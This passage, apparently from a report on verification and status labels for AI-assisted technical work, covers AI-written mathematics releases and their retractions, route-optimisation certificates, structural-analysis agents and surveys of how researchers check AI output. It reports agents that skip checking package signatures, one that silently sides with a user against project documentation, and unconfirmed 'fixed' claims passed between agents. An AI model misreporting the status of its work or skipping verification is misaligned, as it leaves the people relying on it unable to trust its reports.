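A smaller supplement tested three frontier models on only the copies with no added signal and those with all four signals. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 trials, which cost about $1 each, before the study reached its spending limit. GPT-5.6 opened nothing in 72 trials, and Kimi K2.6 opened a signal once in 72. Half of the trials for GPT-5.6 and Kimi had no added signal. GPT-5.6 opened nothing in the 36 trials with added signals, but with so few trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 8%.

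The agents had some reason not to check, because the user had given them a local copy and asked them to install it, which suggests that the user already trusted it. An agent that downloads an unfamiliar package from the internet has more reason to check. The containers also had no network access, so most installations failed. Shan used one fixed prompt in each set-up, and an instruction to verify the signature first might have changed the result considerably.

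Agents sometimes act on what a project's files contain. In Parikh's scenarios, a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code never complied without mentioning the conflict, and neither did three of the models tested in another set-up, including Fable 5. Codex CLI complied without mentioning it in all six replies. An agent may be more likely to use a document that bears directly on its task than a signature file that nobody has mentioned.

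Believing an unearned label is also a risk. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* warns that an agent that reads "fixed" in another agent's message may skip its own precautions. A second agent that built on all ten fixes in that study would have relied on four that nobody could confirm.

Shan concludes that the program running the agent has to check signatures before every installation, because neither a more expensive model nor an approval prompt led agents to check them. The study did not test such a program, so it supports this remedy only indirectly. Sun and colleagues used a similar rule on two of their three benchmarks. If an agent tried to finish without a certificate, the program sent it back to work, up to three times.

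An engineering office could enforce the check when it releases drawings. A script would compare the drawing's fingerprint with the one in the label, confirm that an authorised checker had signed the label, and block the release if either test failed. This would stop the release of any drawing edited after the check, whether or not the agent reads labels.

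## Cases and surveys from AI-assisted technical work

A release gate helps only if the labels it relies on are accurate and someone corrects any that turn out to be wrong. Several AI-assisted projects have published results with a stated status, with the largest release coming from mathematics. Some projects have already had to withdraw part of what they published.

### OpenAI's 719 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems to a public repository. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the repository came with rules for revising and citing the papers, and the company had drawn on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study.

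An earlier, smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was easier to label because every argument was formalised in Lean. People prepared the manuscripts with the model that had found the arguments, and the model then wrote the formalisations. In the larger October release, only about 42% of the top-line results had a Lean formalisation. Eigner and colleagues quote a warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

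By the definitions used here, the formalised results are tool-checked. The rest could be anything from an unverified draft to a proof that an expert has read line by line. The same warning covers them all, so it doesn't help a mathematician decide which to read first.

Even the 42% figure is easy to misread. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) gives the underlying counts as 300 top-line results and 719 manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) lists the same percentage among figures for the 372 problems, but 42% of 372 is only about 156. It also reports several other facts about the release that a reader could confuse with correctness.

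| What the release discloses | Extent | What a reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lean certificate | 42% | Whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim |
| Full solution | 63% of problems | Whether the proof is right, if it has no certificate |
| Solution of special cases only | Another 27% of problems | Whether those cases include the one they need |
| Prompts and a summary of the model's attempts | 10 proofs | How the model reached the other results |

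According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. That comparison is much easier for some results than for others. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function, so a specialist can quickly compare it with the paper. A statement that depends on pages of new definitions would take much longer to compare. A label could usefully indicate how much a formal statement depends on new definitions.

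### What the corrections showed

The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, so presumably none of the three had been formalised.

By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. The withdrawals and repairs affected 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%. This is a minimum, because it includes only errors people found in four days.

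The actual share of false claims could be much higher among the unformalised results. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372. Suppose it claims a false result on 1% of the problems it can't solve. About 37 of the 372 claims, or 10%, would then be false. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a reader needs to know how many problems the model tried. A Lean proof removes this concern, because it holds no matter how many attempts came before it.

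A paper's status also depends on the papers it cites. One 62-page manuscript is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of those results and the manuscript's own argument had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole proof would have about an 86% chance of being right. When OpenAI withdraws or repairs a paper, it has to re-examine every paper that relies on that one, as it did with the sign error. An engineering office would likewise need a list of dependencies to know which drawings use a faulty load calculation.

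In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes Lean-verified claims but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and he does not claim to know that a result is true before studying it personally. Someone who only wants to use a theorem can reasonably rely on Lean, just as engineers rely on a well-tested solver, but the certificate gives little insight into why the theorem is true.

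Friedman also notes that a mathematics paper rarely lists a company as its author. No named person answers for the argument in these papers, whereas the students who relaxed on seeing their tutor's name had a person to trust. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". That description is fair for the unformalised papers, but people outside the company are left to do most of the remaining checking.

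### Reported, confirmed and fixed

Software maintainers also receive AI-produced reports of security flaws in bulk. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI. Readers of any such list need to distinguish three statuses that are evidence of different things, even though they sound like steps towards certainty.

| Status | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The finder has told the maintainers | Whether the flaw is real |
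| Confirmed | Someone other than the finder has reproduced it | How serious it is, and whether anyone will repair it |
| Fixed | The maintainers have released a change | Whether the change works, and whether users have installed it |

Only confirmation is an independent check of the finding. A fix usually means the maintainers believed the report, though they may make an easy change as a precaution without reproducing the problem.

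Suppose an AI system reports 1,000 flaws and maintainers fix 50 in the first month. Even if each fix removed a real flaw, anywhere from 5% to 100% of the reports could be correct, because the number of fixes depends mostly on how much time the maintainers have. An outside team could estimate the system's accuracy by trying to reproduce a random sample of 100 reports.

The 50 fixes measure how much safer users are so far, but they don't measure accuracy, and the 1,000 reports don't measure benefit. The same applies if a checking agent flags errors in 100 bracket reports. "Error reported" gives an engineer a reason to look, "error confirmed" a reason to stop the drawing, and "error fixed" a reason to check the new version.

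### Two retractions in KAYROS

KAYROS is an open-source program that plans delivery routes when travel times change during the day. Florian Rascoussier, then a doctoral student, built it in about two weeks with AI agents, mainly Claude Fable 5. In *KAYROS*, Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) describe the program and two occasions when they had to retract its results.

The program chooses each vehicle's departure time as well as its route. In one small example, a vehicle leaves the depot at time 0, waits two hours for a customer to open, and returns at 8. If it leaves at 2, it still returns at 8, so the route takes six hours instead of eight.

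A plan like this can come with two claims. The first is that the route is possible and takes six hours, which a separate program can confirm by recalculating the times. The second is that no better plan exists, which requires the solver to rule out every alternative. The checking program can't detect whether the solver missed any.

KAYROS therefore issues an optimality certificate only under a fixed protocol. The exact solver runs four times, once for each combination of two ways of starting and two search settings, and every run must complete the search and reach the same solution. The outside checker recalculates the cost. Before a new version of the solver may publish certificates, it must pass comparisons on different computers, randomised tests, tests on particular groups of problems, and a rerun of the four-run protocol.

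The first retraction concerned data in which travel times jump suddenly. The solver could handle only continuous changes, so the first version replaced each jump with a very steep slope. These slopes interacted badly with the solver's numerical tolerances, although the change had looked harmless. KAYROS also has a faster search method, which finds good routes without trying to prove that they are the best, and it eventually found better solutions than 43 that were labelled optimal in the store. The team retracted all 160 certificates for that group of problems, at least 27% of which had been wrong.

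The second error was harder to detect. At certain points in a route, several durations are possible, depending on when the vehicle left. The solver should have kept the shortest, but it checked only one and sometimes discarded a route that would have improved the plan. All four runs made this mistake and produced the same wrong certificate. Two versions of the faster search then found a better route.

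After repairing the solver, the team reran the protocol on all 1,352 problems in the four older groups. The rerun reproduced 466 of the 468 existing certificates with the same values. The team withdrew the false certificate and another on which the four runs now disagreed.

Rascoussier and colleagues acknowledge that their controls did not stop invalid claims from being released. The errors came to light because anyone could refute a certificate by finding a shorter route, without understanding the solver. "Stress at the bend is 180 MPa under 800 N" is a better label than "verified" alone because it makes a specific claim that an engineer with a strain gauge could prove wrong.

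The team also handled the retractions well, keeping the routes as "best known" solutions and removing only the claim that they were optimal. A company could still use such a route for its deliveries. Similarly, an office that finds a flaw in a bracket's analysis may be able to downgrade the drawing from "released" to "for coordination" instead of deleting it.

As of August 2026, the public store held 704 certificates, covering 34% of the 2,072 problems in the relevant groups. If a search runs out of time or memory, the program marks it as unfinished and does not count it as a weaker kind of certificate.

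Some outside evidence supports the 704 certificates. In one group of problems, 103 of the 114 certificates reproduce a published optimum, and none contradicts one. But the solver extends code from the team that published those optima, so the two sets of results could share an error. For 234 of the 238 certificates on newer problems, the faster search had already found the certified value. A search that good would probably have exposed many false certificates, though it and the solver could still miss the same route.

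The case shows that a carefully designed label can be wrong even when four runs agree. It can't show how often this happens elsewhere, or whether a team without AI would have made fewer mistakes. Rascoussier estimates that the work took more than 100 hours and over $4,000 in AI fees, and would have taken at least two years without AI, but nobody did it without AI for comparison. Rascoussier also brought years of notes, test problems and prototypes to the project, which most people starting such a collaboration would not have.

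### A record at every stage

KAYROS attaches its certificate to a finished answer. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a record at every stage of a structural analysis, so that an engineer can see where something went wrong.

In StructureClaw, an AI agent turns a request into a structural model that contains the geometry, materials, supports and loads. The system validates the model, runs the analysis and any design checks it supports, and writes a report. Each step must use the previous step's saved output, not the agent's memory of the conversation. Each validation record stays linked to the model it covers, and the report can use only files that exist. If an analysis program isn't available, the system records that, and the agent may not fill in a number.

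For the bracket, this would prevent an agent from validating a 5 mm plate, analysing a 4 mm one and reporting the two as a single result. Validation also checks for missing supports and incomplete load definitions. The misread load could still pass validation, because 500 N is a valid entry.

Qin and colleagues tested the system on 150 tasks. Fifty were ordinary analyses. Another 50 had missing, contradictory or unsupported information, so an agent might have to ask a question or decline to run the analysis. The last 50 started from images or drawing files. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed every check required for the task.

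On the ordinary tasks, nine AI models each made three attempts under two conditions. They had only general structural guidance in one and could use the full set of specialised instructions and checks in the other.

| Result on the 50 ordinary tasks | General guidance | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Structural model matched the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Passed every required check | 22.0% | 82.9% |
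| Passed every check in all three attempts | 14.0% | 67.3% |

With general guidance, agents produced the required model file in 87.0% of attempts. The label "structural model created" would have been true of all of these attempts, but only about a quarter of them succeeded overall (22.0 ÷ 87.0). Among attempts whose model matched the reference, 88% succeeded. It is therefore far better to label whether the model matches the reference than whether the file exists.

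An office can't run that check on new work. The researchers compared each model with a correct one prepared in advance, and nobody has a correct model of a bracket that an agent has just designed. The office would need an independently built model or a measurement as evidence. It could use the researchers' method on past projects to learn which stages its agents usually get wrong.

The improvement from 22.0% to 82.9% also doesn't show that keeping records makes agents more accurate, because the two conditions differed in guidance, tool selection, validation and expected outputs, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran one model, GLM-5.2, with the same engineering tools in a general-purpose agent program called OpenClaw. The model succeeded in 96.7% of attempts there, compared with 97.3% in StructureClaw, but took about twice as long. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from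 the engineering instructions and tools, which work almost as well in another system.

Success also depended heavily on the model. With the full workflow, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 97.3% of attempts and the weakest model, MiniMax-M3, in 50.0%. MiniMax-M3 passed all three attempts on only 18% of tasks, so one successful run was weak evidence that it would succeed again.

### How researchers check AI-written code

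These projects put unusual effort into checking. Surveys give some idea of how people check AI output in ordinary work. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers, most of them at US universities. Each account described one recent programming task and how the researcher had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The table shows the share of accounts that mentioned each method, out of the 506 that were clear enough to classify. Some mentioned more than one.

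| How the researcher judged the code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Relied on their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Checked documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared it with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or another person to check | 2.0% |
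| Worked out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Most of this code would qualify as "self-checked" at best. Running a program can reveal a crash but not a misread load. Comparing the output with a known result is more likely to expose that kind of error, but only about one in 13 accounts mentioned such a comparison.

The figure for test suites is probably too low. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly described a set of tests. In the same survey, 28.7% of respondents said they regularly used unit tests, which check small parts of a program, and 33.6% said they regularly used code review. Some respondents may have left a routine check out of a short answer, and others may have reasonably decided that a small change, such as new colours in a bar chart, didn't need one.

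The findings on confidence matter more for labels. Researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported, and was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI tool and themselves. If a colleague marks a result "carefully checked", the label may therefore reflect the colleague's confidence more than the check. A label that names the specific check, such as "compared with the hand calculation on page 4", is harder to write without having done it.

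Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves, yet both groups reported similar methods of checking. The survey ran in July and August 2025, and 61.7% of respondents mainly used ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about people who now hand whole projects to agents.

Larger surveys that O'Brien and colleagues cite mostly measured how many people use AI. In a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two German organisations, 43.2% used it to write code. Lee and colleagues did ask about checking in their survey of 319 knowledge workers, and people with more confidence in the AI reported scrutinising its output less. This fits the experiments on automation bias, but a survey can't establish whether people check less because they trust the tool or trust it because earlier checks found nothing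 wrong.

### Approving a summary without checking it

Some systems pause until a person approves the output, which is meant to make people check it. In CoSLR, a system for writing literature reviews, AI agents draft research questions, search for papers, summarise them and write a report. At several points, the work stops until a researcher makes a decision.

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 63 students, researchers and professionals about the system. After only a short time with it, 22 of them (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Allowing for chance alone, the share among similar people could be from about 24% to 47%.

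A label that records an approval does not show whether the approver read the summary. CoSLR moves on in the same way whether someone who trusts the summary clicks "approve" without reading it or approves it after an hour of careful reading, and an "approved by a researcher" label would be true in both cases.

But the answers describe what people thought they would do. Some of the 22 might check carefully once their name was on a published review, and some of the other 41 might approve everything when a deadline was close. Islam and colleagues did not report how many errors in the summaries each group caught, so the survey can't show whether those who said they would check were better at catching them.

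Self-reports of effort have the same problem, as the circuit-board experiment showed. Work records, such as the code-review data that He and colleagues analysed, can be more useful. A checkpoint could record which source papers a reviewer opened and what edits they made. If the log shows that someone approved a 20-page summary after 15 seconds without opening any of the papers, the system should leave the summary marked as unchecked.
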